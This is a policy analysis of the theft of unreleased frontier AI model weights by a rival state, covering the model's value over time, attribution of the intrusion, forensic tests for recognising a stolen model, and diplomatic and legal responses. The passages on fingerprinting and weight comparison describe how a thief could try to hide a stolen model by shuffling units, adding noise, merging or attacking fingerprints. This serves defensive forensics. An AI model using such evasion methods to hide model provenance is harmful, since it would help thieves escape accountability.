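Published estimates make a six-month gap between the United States and China plausible. The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cited expert estimates that China was seven to ten months behind. By October 2026, researchers were saying that China's embrace of open-weight models was closing the gap, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Comparisons of released models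 understate the value of the example theft, though, because the developer had not yet released the stolen model. A rival three months behind the best released models would be six months behind a model that its developer has held back for three months.

Suppose that the stolen model's value at any moment is proportional to the lead it still gives the rival, and that this lead shrinks steadily from six months to zero. The first month then accounts for 31% of the total value (1 − (5/6)²). A rival that used the model immediately would get nearly a third of the benefit before the developer noticed anything. If setup took a month, the rival would lose that share.

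Better chips add to the stolen model's value by making it cheaper to run. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Rubin offers five times the inference computing power of its predecessor, Blackwell, and Huawei promises a similar jump from the Atlas 950 to the Atlas 960. But cheaper computing also reduces the model's value by helping other companies build and run models that can replace it. Large savings that come after a year therefore do little for the rival, because by then it should have a better model to run.

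If the stolen model makes the rival's research *s* times as fast, the rival builds a model to match it after 6/*s* months, or four months if *s* is 1.5. Banerjee's hypothetical model, which makes AI research five times as fast, would shorten this to 36 days, six days after the example theft is discovered. A rival short of chips would probably gain much less, since its agents can design experiments faster than it can run them. Even so, this is the case in which the damage outlasts the stolen model, because faster research improves every model that follows. Secrets that the rival steals with the model's help will also keep their value after the model is outdated.

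### What the rival may want it for

Cyber operations need the fewest chips. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could use stolen models to find zero-days and write malware that avoids detection. A few hundred agents can search a lot of software, and one exploitable flaw may give access to thousands of networks. A single cabinet of chips is enough, so limits on the rival's chip supply would not prevent this use.

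AI research needs many more chips. The agents might fit in a few cabinets, but the experiments they propose also need chips, and training a new frontier model needs far more. Distillation is a cheaper option. The Cipher Brief points out that China could transfer a stolen model's abilities to smaller models that cost less to run. At the speeds in the table, one Huawei cabinet would produce about 560 million tokens a day, enough for a training set of 10 billion tokens in about 18 days. The rival would still need chips to train the smaller model.

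The amount of hardware a military would need depends on the task. A staff that uses the model to plan operations or analyse intelligence could manage with a few cabinets. A drone cannot carry 3 terabytes of weights and the chips to run them, so weapons would need a small distilled model. Surveillance of a whole population would need nearly as much hardware as the national deployment, although a cheaper model might do most of that work well enough.

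Selling access to the public also takes many chips, and Banerjee doubts that it would be profitable. He expects the developer to release its best model and undercut the thief, because the developer has more chips and lower costs. A public service would also let the developer test whether the thief's model is its own.

The thief needs no chips to sell the weights to another state. Banerjee guesses that a buyer might pay $100 million or more but is not sure the weights would be worth that much, particularly if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The buyer would need chips of its own, and each sale adds someone who could reveal the theft. Publishing the weights requires no chips either. Hacktivists might do it on principle, but Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to, because being exposed as the thief would harm its diplomatic relations.

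A state has less reason to keep stolen weights to itself as time passes. The U.S. Intelligence Community warned in 1999 that China, having obtained more modern nuclear technology, might be less concerned about sharing its older technology. Similarly, once the rival has a better model of its own, it gives up little by passing the stolen one to an ally. If that ally is years behind, the model would still be a large advance for it. The assessors should therefore keep watching for signs of a transfer after the six months end.

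## Tying the intrusion to a state

Software owners can start patching before anyone knows who took the weights, but a government must identify the culprit before it can protest, impose sanctions or retaliate. Investigators call this attribution. Lin points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that the word can mean identifying a machine, the person at the keyboard or the party ultimately responsible. Network engineers can block an intruder once they know the machine, while prosecutors need a person. Diplomats need to know which government, if any, was responsible, which is usually the hardest to establish.

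### From log files to a government

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as work on three layers. Technical analysts establish how the intruder got in and what they did. Operational analysts combine this evidence with other intelligence and develop competing explanations. Senior analysts and officials then judge who was responsible and why. Investigators move back and forth between the layers, and uncertainty usually grows at the higher ones, since a log file may show how the intruder got in but won't show who ordered the intrusion.

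The technical analysts look for several kinds of traces:

- Tools: hackers reuse code to save effort. Researchers were fairly sure that the authors of Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, also wrote the spying program Duqu, because the two shared rare modules. Widely available tools prove little.
- Infrastructure: hackers often use the same servers and domain names for several break-ins. If they rent a server, the provider may have registration details and logs.
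- Working hours: in 2014, US prosecutors indicted five Chinese army officers whose malware checked for instructions only during Shanghai business hours, with a break for lunch.
- Language: the security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in the file names and an encryption key of a spying program called Careto.

Rid and Buchanan note that working hours and language are easy to fake. Both will probably become even weaker evidence, because hackers can leave AI agents running all night and have a model write their code.

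Security companies and intelligence agencies link break-ins that have similar tools, infrastructure and targets, and attribute them to a named group of hackers, such as APT1. If the example theft matches a group already linked to a government, investigators can save months. But companies draw the boundaries between groups differently, and someone still has to connect the group to an organisation. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike once did this by tracing the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had pictures of his office, and details in them led to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

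Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages and human sources. In the late 1990s, spies broke into computers at the Pentagon, NASA and several universities in a campaign investigators called Moonlight Maze. The Pentagon's team checked old overhead photographs of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, only this wider search let investigators attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. They conclude that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

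The final judgement is partly legal. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do and for what private hackers do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Evidence that hackers live in a country, or that its government tolerates them, does not meet that test.

### What a confidence level means

A 2018 guide to cyber attribution from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence defines three levels of confidence:

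- High confidence: the evidence is beyond a reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative.
- Moderate confidence: the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial.
- Low confidence: more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps.

Agencies that share evidence can still have different levels of confidence in the same judgement. In January 2017, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all judged that Russia's president had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and FBI had high confidence, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

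In the example theft, analysts might have only moderate confidence that the rival directed the intrusion if the tools match a known group's but no intercepted message mentions the weights. Officials who omit that confidence level from public statements would overstate the analysts' findings.

### How long public attribution has taken

The table covers five major operations. Hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures, and others stole the records of about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency. The destructive program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds espionage campaign in 2020. In the Microsoft Exchange case, hackers broke into tens of thousands of email servers.

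The last column applies each delay to the example theft, again assuming that the stolen model's value is proportional to a lead that shrinks steadily over six months. On the day of discovery, 69% of the value is still to come.

| Incident | Discovered or disclosed | Formal public attribution | Delay | Stolen model's value still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 24, 2014 | December 19, 2014: the FBI names North Korea | 25 days | 48% |
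| Office of Personnel Management | April 2015 | February 10, 2020: the US attorney general blames China | Nearly 5 years | None |
| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | February 15, 2018: Britain and the US name the Russian military | 233 days | None |
| SolarWinds | December 13, 2020 | April 15, 2021: the White House names Russia's foreign intelligence service | 123 days | 2% |
| Microsoft Exchange | March 2, 2021 | July 19, 2021: the US and allies name hackers tied to China's Ministry of State Security | 139 days | Under 1% |

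Only the Sony attribution came early enough to matter much. If attribution took as long as it did for SolarWinds or Exchange, the 150 days that remain at discovery would have shrunk to 27 or 11, respectively, by the time the government named the rival. These cases may make attribution look faster than it usually is, because the table leaves out every intrusion that no government has publicly attributed.

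Officials have often named a suspect sooner, though. US agencies called the SolarWinds hackers "likely Russian in origin" after 23 days. At that point after a model theft, half of the stolen model's value would still be unrealized. The director of national intelligence called China the leading suspect in the personnel records theft about ten weeks after its discovery. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the Exchange break-ins on the day it disclosed them.

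Governments also spend part of the delay on diplomacy. The White House announced sanctions together with the SolarWinds attribution, and the Exchange statement needed the agreement of many allies. Governments could shorten this part by agreeing on wording and procedure in advance. The investigation is harder to speed up, and Rid and Buchanan warn that giving investigators less time lowers the quality of the result. The Sony case was quick partly because the NSA had, according to the New York Times, been inside North Korean networks since 2010. Agencies that want a fast answer about stolen weights therefore need access to the likely thieves' networks before the theft.

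For the example theft, a hedged statement within a month looks more useful than a confident one after five.

### Insiders, contractors and brokers

An insider who carries the weights out on a drive leaves no malware or foreign server to examine. Investigators then depend on door records, file access, travel, payments and private messages. Finding malware does not rule out an insider. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a US House committee, Mahmood (2026) warns that insiders can point outside hackers to the right targets and cover up the evidence.

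Mahmood also told the committee that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China. These facts may justify closer protection of the weights, but they are not evidence against any particular employee, since thousands of innocent people fit the same description. The inquiry into the W88 warhead is a warning. Its main suspect, the Taiwanese-American scientist Wen Ho Lee, spent nine months in solitary confinement. Prosecutors then dropped 58 of the 59 charges, none of which was for espionage, and the judge apologised to him.

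Contractors make a state's role harder to establish. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. They said the company sometimes broke into networks at the request of Chinese security agencies, and at other times did so on its own initiative and then tried to sell the agencies what it had found. If a company like this stole weights on its own initiative and sold them to a state a week later, the state would have the model without having ordered the theft. The damage assessment would be almost the same as if it had ordered the theft, but the legal case against it would be weaker.

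Criminals could also steal weights and sell them to a state through a broker. In February 2026, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools, over the theft and resale of American trade secrets, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. The seller was Peter Williams, an Australian manager at an American defence contractor, who had pleaded guilty. Evidence on the contractor's computers could lead investigators to Williams but not to whoever uses the tools now. To identify a state that bought stolen weights, investigators would have to follow the payment, find a human source or recognise the model in use.

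### The Linwei Ding case

American prosecutors have proved that Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, stole AI secrets, but not that he did it for China. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding copied more than two thousand pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centers and, as far as the charges show, included no model weights. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own AI company. In late 2023 he applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government, saying he would help China achieve internationally competitive computing power.

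A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents (Eichensehr 2020). In April, Mahmood told the House committee that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted Ding's thefts and that Ding meant to benefit China's national AI programme.

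Judge Vince Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer that Ding meant to benefit a Chinese government body when he uploaded files in spring 2023 (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*). On August 20 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The application to Shanghai came months after the uploads, so it was weak evidence of Ding's intent when he made them.

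On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex).

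Prosecutors usually prove intent to benefit a government through messages, payments or a documented relationship, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. A state that recruits an insider at an AI developer could avoid leaving such evidence by having the insider deal only with a private company. A response to stolen weights also can't wait as long as the case against Ding, the former Google engineer, took. The jury reached its verdict 22 months after his arrest, and his acquittal on the espionage charges came more than three years after his last upload.

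### False flags

A thief can also plant clues that point to someone else, which investigators call a false flag. In February 2018, malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of it resembled North Korean malware, and some analysts blamed North Korea. Kaspersky then found that the attackers had forged a hidden header to match a North Korean program. In 2020, the United States indicted Russian military intelligence officers for the attack.

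Planted clues are dangerous because an impostor can plant several at once. Suppose that investigators start with even odds that a rival state carried out the theft, then find three clues, each twice as likely to appear if that state was responsible as if it was not. If the clues are independent, the odds rise to eight to one, a probability of about 89%. If a single impostor could have planted all three, they count for little more than one clue, and the probability is about 67%. Investigators therefore need different kinds of evidence, such as an intercepted conversation or a payment, that the same impostor could not easily have faked.

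According to The Cipher Brief, a false flag can be meant to weaken public confidence in attribution, and so reduce the political will to respond, even if it doesn't fool intelligence services, which have other sources. A rival state that stole model weights might need to create only enough doubt to keep American allies from joining a statement blaming it.

The Chinese government makes its own false-flag accusations. In 2024, China's national computer virus centre accused the United States of inventing the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon. It pointed to Marble, a leaked CIA tool for disguising code, which could insert text in Chinese and other foreign languages. Marble is real, but its existence does not show that anyone used it to frame China, and several US allies have endorsed the findings on Volt Typhoon. China has also said that governments need sufficient evidence before they attribute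 an attack. That demand is fair, and the United States often does not publish enough evidence to meet it.

### How much proof each response needs

A useful rule is to act when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. If a correct accusation brings a benefit *B* and a wrong one does harm *C*, the government should accuse only if the probability that it is right exceeds

*p* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

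If a wrong public accusation does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 80%, where "very likely" begins on the intelligence agencies' scale. If a mistaken private warning does only a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 9%. Nobody can measure *B* and *C* precisely, but because the thresholds can differ this much, using one standard of proof for every response would be a mistake.

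The law sets its own standards for sanctions and convictions. Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, the president must sanction foreigners he finds have "knowingly engaged in or benefited from" significant theft of American trade secrets. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023), one qualifying condition is that the theft poses a significant threat to US national security or the economy. The act does not require proof that a government was involved.

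| Response | Standard of proof | Must someone show a state's involvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning to other developers | Reasonable suspicion, in practice | No |
| Public blame | No fixed legal standard; usually high confidence | Yes |
| Sanctions under the trade-secrets act | A finding by the president | No |
| Conviction for trade-secret theft | Beyond a reasonable doubt | No |
| Conviction for economic espionage | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Yes, at least an intent to benefit one or knowledge that the theft would |

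Because of these differences, the State Department was able to impose sanctions on Ding's company and four Chinese investment entities in October 2026, two months after his acquittal on the espionage charges. In the example theft, the government could likewise act against a company that uses the stolen model, even if officials cannot yet prove who ordered the theft.

Publishing evidence makes an accusation more believable but can expose the source. After Russian hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee, US agencies released malware samples and technical details in December 2016, but their report contained little forensic evidence to confirm the government's earlier attribution, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*. Rid and Buchanan argue for more openness because it lets outside experts improve the analysis and other companies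 defend themselves. Publishing evidence can also disrupt the hackers. After the security company Mandiant exposed APT1 in 2013, the group's known activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for another four months or so.

After a weight theft, protecting an intelligence source is often more valuable than publicly accusing the rival state, because an agent or intercept that reveals where the rival keeps the model may also be the only way to learn what the rival does with it. To make the accusation without exposing the source, the government could publish traces from the developer's own network, which the rival will expect investigators to have, and show the remaining evidence to allies in private.

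### Blaming the wrong state

A false accusation would embarrass the government and might provoke the wrongly accused state to retaliate, while the real thief kept using the model. *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution (2019)* argues that confident attribution is especially valuable because cyber intrusions could set off wider conflict.

Few states could make full use of a frontier model, which narrows the list of suspects but also makes investigators more likely to wrongly blame the state they already suspect. Almost everyone in Washington expects China to be the thief. Analysts who share that expectation may read ambiguous clues as pointing to China, and another state could copy a Chinese group's methods, knowing that investigators will find the result plausible. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts and their managers tend to produce the findings they expect,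 and that organisations can amplify this bias as reports move upward.

They suggest that a separate team repeat the whole process when the stakes are high enough, as they would be here. The second team should have to make the best case for each alternative explanation (another state, a criminal seller or an insider acting alone) and say what evidence to expect if it were true. In the example theft, this team could start while the first is still working, so that the check adds days rather than weeks.

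Extreme caution is also risky, because states may stop worrying about getting caught if they learn that accusations never come or have no consequences. A government that isn't sure who stole the weights can still tell the main suspect privately what it has found and ask for an explanation. If the suspect is innocent, a private mistake does much less damage than a public one, provided that the message does not reveal how the government knows.

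## Recognising a stolen model in use

The rival may use the stolen model under a new name. How well the developer can prove the model's origin depends on what the developer can examine. If the rival publishes the weights, the developer can compare them with its own. If the rival only sells access, the developer can examine only the model's answers. If the rival uses the model in secret, the developer has nothing to test.

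### Comparing two sets of weights

A model's weights are set to random numbers before training. Two models with different random starts end up with different weights, even if they learn from the same text in the same way. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to test whether one model could derive from another. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test is designed to refute, is that the two models had independent random starts.

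Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing elements called hidden units. A layer works equally well with its units in any order, as long as their connections move with them, so the order is an accident of the random start. Further training changes the units but leaves them in their places. The main test has four steps:

1. In one layer, pair each unit of the first model with a unit of the second, choosing the pairs so that their weights are as similar as possible overall.
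2. Measure how well the pairing preserves the order of the units, using Spearman's rank correlation, *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)), where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position between the two units of a pair.
3. Convert *r* into a p-value, the chance that independent models would preserve the order at least this well.
4. Combine the p-values of all layers into one.

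If one model derives from the other, each unit usually pairs with the one in the same position, so *r* is close to 1. If the models are independent, the pairing is random and *r* is close to 0. Because the p-values are exact, the developer can choose its false-positive rate in advance. If it accepts a match only when p is below one in a million, it will wrongly flag about one independent model in a million. This rate holds whatever the suspect's owner did, provided the developer's own training treated all units alike, as standard methods do.

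Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design. The test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train the original model. Two models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random starts did not match.

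A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the units, so the researchers built a second version. It pairs the units twice, using two parts of the layer that a thief must shuffle in the same way to keep the model working, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Its p-values are not provably exact, but they behaved as exact ones would on the 141 independent model pairs. This version still found the match after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works after pruning (cutting out parts of a model to make it smaller), and could identify which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had been used in a smaller one.

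Other methods of comparing weights vary in how reliably they detect related models. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested five on a shared benchmark. With thresholds that wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, the methods detected between 37% and 100% of related pairs, and Zhang and Goldstein's own method did best. They also tried to hide a match by adding random noise to the weights. Noise that reduced a model to guessing on a knowledge test barely weakened the match, so a thief would ruin the model before disguising it this way.

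Merging, or blending the weights of several models, does little to hide a stolen model's origin either. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recovered the proportions of a three-model blend to within about one percentage point. It also produced no false positives in 107 pairs of unrelated models, although with so few pairs the true rate could be as high as 2.8%.

These comparisons show that a model descends from the developer's, but not which copy the thief took. A forensic watermark could identify the copy, because it differs from server to server. The one that Brown and colleagues tested survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but that was a light test, since Llemma's further training was more than 600,000 times as long. A thief who compresses the weights heavily before sending them out would also alter them far more than the test did. The watermark takes so little effort to add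 that it is still worth including, but the developer shouldn't count on it surviving.

### Testing the answers

A developer that can only send questions to the suspect model needs something distinctive to look for in the replies. It can plant a fingerprint by training its own model to give set replies to secret prompts, such as a particular nonsense word in reply to a meaningless string. In the example theft, the stolen copy has a fingerprint only if the developer planted one before the model was copied.

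An unrelated model could give a set reply by chance. If it does so with probability *q* for each prompt, and the developer sends *n* prompts and requires at least *m* set replies, the probability of a false match is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *m* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* prompts from *n*. Suppose that *q* is 1%, which is high for a nonsense reply, and that the developer checks 1,000 unrelated AI services. Suppose also that the thief has trained the stolen model further, so that each prompt now works only 40% of the time.

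| Prompts sent | Set replies required | Chance of at least one false match in 1,000 services | Chance of recognising the stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | 83% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 in 41,000 | 37% |
| 50 | 10 | 1 in 14 million | 99.9% |

With ten prompts, the developer must choose between false alarms and missed thefts, while fifty nearly remove the problem. But the calculation assumes that the prompts succeed or fail independently. A filter that blocks strange prompts might block all fifty, and a model trained on a leaked list of them might answer them all. The rival also sees every prompt that reaches its service, so the developer should use ordinary-looking accounts and hold some prompts back.

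*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that, after further training on French conversations, one older method's secret prompts still worked 40% of the time in one model but never in two smaller ones. Another older method's prompts failed in all three. The paper's own method spreads a faint statistical pattern over all answers of a chosen kind. This pattern survived every change the researchers tried, including further training, pruning and paraphrasing of the answers.

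Newer fingerprints also do well. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports 57 detections in 57 tests and no false match on three clean models, though three models are far too few to estimate a false-positive rate. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), the fingerprint survived merges in which the marked model contributed only 40%, while several older methods degraded sharply.

A determined thief is a harder test of a fingerprint than ordinary changes to a model. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes as someone running a stolen model and trying to hide it might. They completely defeated all ten while keeping the model useful to customers. The later 2026 methods may hold up better, but a fingerprint test that finds no match should not clear a suspect.

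Comparing models' ordinary answers is less reliable than looking for a fingerprint. Zhu and colleagues measured how differently pairs of models predict the next token. CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did. Shared unusual knowledge is better evidence. In 2024, people who suspected that Llama3-V was a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM tested it on rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient Chinese script, and the project turned out to be largely copied.

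A developer that planted no identifying marks in its model can still test a suspect model using the order of its own training data. A model tends to memorise best the data it was trained on last, so if the suspect's memorisation follows that order, it probably derives from the developer's model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) turns this into an exact test. The test needs either a great many tokens from the suspect or the retraining of several models, but the theft of a frontier model would easily justify the effort.

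Distillation trains a new model on the original's answers without copying its weights, so comparing weights makes the two models look independent. But a fingerprint in the original's answers may pass to the new model. In *The Shape of Ownership*, the new model inherited the fingerprint even when only 5% of the training answers came from the relevant subject. A matching fingerprint therefore can't show whether someone stole the weights or only trained a model on the original's answers.

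The example theft is easier to judge because the stolen model was unreleased, so outsiders had no normal way to collect its answers. If each of the developer's models has its own fingerprint, a match with the unreleased one points to stolen weights or to misuse of access inside the company. If the rival distils the stolen model and releases only the distilled version, an inherited fingerprint might be the only trace left.

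### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On June 30, 2025, the Chinese company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model by its domestic competitor Alibaba. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun et al., 2025), argues that Huawei enlarged the Qwen model and trained it further.

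The accusers measured how widely the weights vary in four parts of every layer, which gave each model four curves from its first layer to its last. The Pangu and Qwen curves had an average correlation of 0.927. Most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7, though pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The accusers also showed that the curves stay similar in a model that Alibaba says it enlarged from a smaller one.

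Other evidence included a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team, according to zhangxinyue (2025), a writer for the Chinese technology site TMTPost. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, mentions a former employee who claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

Huawei's research lab denied the accusation on July 5, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that Huawei acknowledged using open-source code but said it had properly licensed and marked it. That answers the point about the copyright notice fairly well, since a developer can reuse code without reusing weights.

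The correlation of 0.927 is harder to dismiss, but it is not a p-value. The accusers compared only twelve models, or 66 pairs, too few to estimate how often unrelated models would score that high. In later studies, the method detected 99% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate on Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, but *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that it gives high scores even to models of independent origin. Both results could be right if related models score even higher, but then 0.927 is weak evidence without scores from many comparable unrelated models.

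The evidence warranted a detailed answer from Huawei but was too weak to establish the origin of Pangu Pro MoE, which Zhang and Goldstein still list as unclear. Someone also deleted the analysis from GitHub. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the analysis, and they argue that anyone who publishes a score should show the scores of unrelated models beside it.

An American developer accusing a foreign state would find this dispute harder to settle, because it could not publish its own weights for others to check. A laboratory trusted by both sides' allies could hold the two models, run several tests and publish the results.

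### What a match proves

A match between weights shows that two models are related but not which came first. Zhu and colleagues' tests can't distinguish whether the first model was derived from the second, the second from the first, or both from a third. A rival accused of theft could therefore claim that the developer had copied the rival's model. To guard against this, the developer can compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that in practice no other file will produce, and deposit it with a third party as soon as training ends.

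A match also doesn't show who took the weights, or even that anyone stole them. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama 2. Meta had published Llama 2, so the match was no sign of theft from Meta, and nobody could identify whoever leaked Miqu from the p-value. In the example theft, the organisation running the model might have bought it from a criminal or received it from an ally. Investigators would still need evidence from the intrusion to name the thief, although they could use a surviving watermark to determine which logs to search.

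Even so, a match would remove most of the doubt about whether the weights had left the developer's network, and it would identify someone who benefits from the theft and could face sanctions for it.

### A model that stays secret

Nearly all these methods fail to detect a stolen model that a state keeps to itself. A hacking unit that runs the model on one rack of chips has no customers and publishes no weights, so the developer could test every public AI service in the world, find nothing, and still not know whether the state has the model.

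Some of the stolen model's output might reach outsiders, such as malware that a victim finds on its network. But tests that identify a model from its text need a large sample, and a short program that a person may have edited is a poor sample.

An intelligence agency inside the rival's network could get stronger evidence without copying all 3 terabytes of weights. Zhang and Goldstein's method can start with just the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. If the stolen model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and uses 16,000 one-byte numbers for each, the table takes up 3.2 gigabytes, about a thousandth of the weights. At ten megabits per second, the agency could copy it in 43 minutes. The government could then be almost certain that the rival has the model, but it could hardly publish the proof without revealing its access to the network.

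## Diplomatic protests, indictments and sanctions

Once a government is sure enough which rival holds the stolen weights, it can protest, prosecute people or impose economic penalties. These measures might limit what the rival does with the model or discourage future thefts.

### From a private protest to tariffs

The table lists the main American options, roughly from mildest to most severe. The speeds apply when officials already have the evidence. IEEPA is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat.

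| Measure | US legal authority | Evidence needed | Speed | Main cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | President's power over foreign relations | No legal minimum | Hours | Tells the rival that someone has noticed |
| Public blame with allies | The same | No legal minimum, but enough to persuade allies | Weeks to months | May expose intelligence sources |
| Indictment | Economic Espionage Act; Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Probable cause to charge; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Months to years | Prosecutors may have to reveal evidence |
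| Expulsion of diplomats | President's power over foreign relations | None | Days | The rival expels Americans in return |
| Entity List designation | Export Control Reform Act | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Days to months | Lost exports; retaliation |
| Asset freeze | IEEPA; Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | An official finding, which may use classified evidence | Days to months | Extra work for banks and cloud companies; retaliation |
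| Tariffs and other broad measures | Section 301 of the Trade Act; IEEPA | For section 301, a finding that a foreign practice is unfair and burdens US commerce | Up to about a year | Higher prices; retaliation against exporters |

Before the government sends a private protest, the developer should expel the intruder, because the protest will reach the people who sent the intruder.

A government needs no evidence to expel diplomats, because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a host country do so at any time without giving a reason. The other country usually retaliates in kind. In July 2020, the United States ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, calling it a centre for stealing intellectual property. Three days later, China ordered the American consulate in Chengdu to close.

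American prosecutors can rarely bring suspects in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, to trial. But criminal charges make it risky for suspects to travel abroad. In 2018, Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft-engine secrets, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls the legal threshold for a listing relatively low. It also says that some companies have got around the list by setting up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks, while others rent American chips in foreign data centres.

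An asset freeze blocks the target's property in the United States and bans Americans from doing business with the target. This can badly hurt a company that needs dollars or foreign customers, but it hardly affects an army hacking unit, which needs neither.

Tariffs take the longest to impose. In August 2017, the US Trade Representative opened a section 301 investigation that covered Chinese hacking of American companies, and the first tariffs took effect almost 11 months later. China retaliated against American exports, including farm products, and the US government paid farmers about $23 billion over two years to offset their losses. China could probably do more harm today by withholding critical minerals because, according to Just Security, the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

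The same article proposes that the government respond to distillation in phases. The government would first put the responsible companies on the Entity List, then freeze the assets of individual executives and account brokers, and finally freeze the companies' assets. At each step, it would state what the companies must do to have the pressure lifted. This approach suits distillation because a company can stop doing it, but a weight theft is usually complete by the time anyone discovers it. If the government waited two months between steps in the example theft, the full freeze would come 120 days after discovery, when less than 3% of the model's value would remain.

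### The 2026 distillation dispute

The closest real test of these measures began in February 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reported attempts to distil their models. Anthropic said the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

The White House responded on April 23 with a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, who advises the president on science and technology. He blamed industrial-scale distillation on foreign entities "principally based in China", according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Kratsios conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. Weight theft, by contrast, gives the thief a model with the original's full performance.

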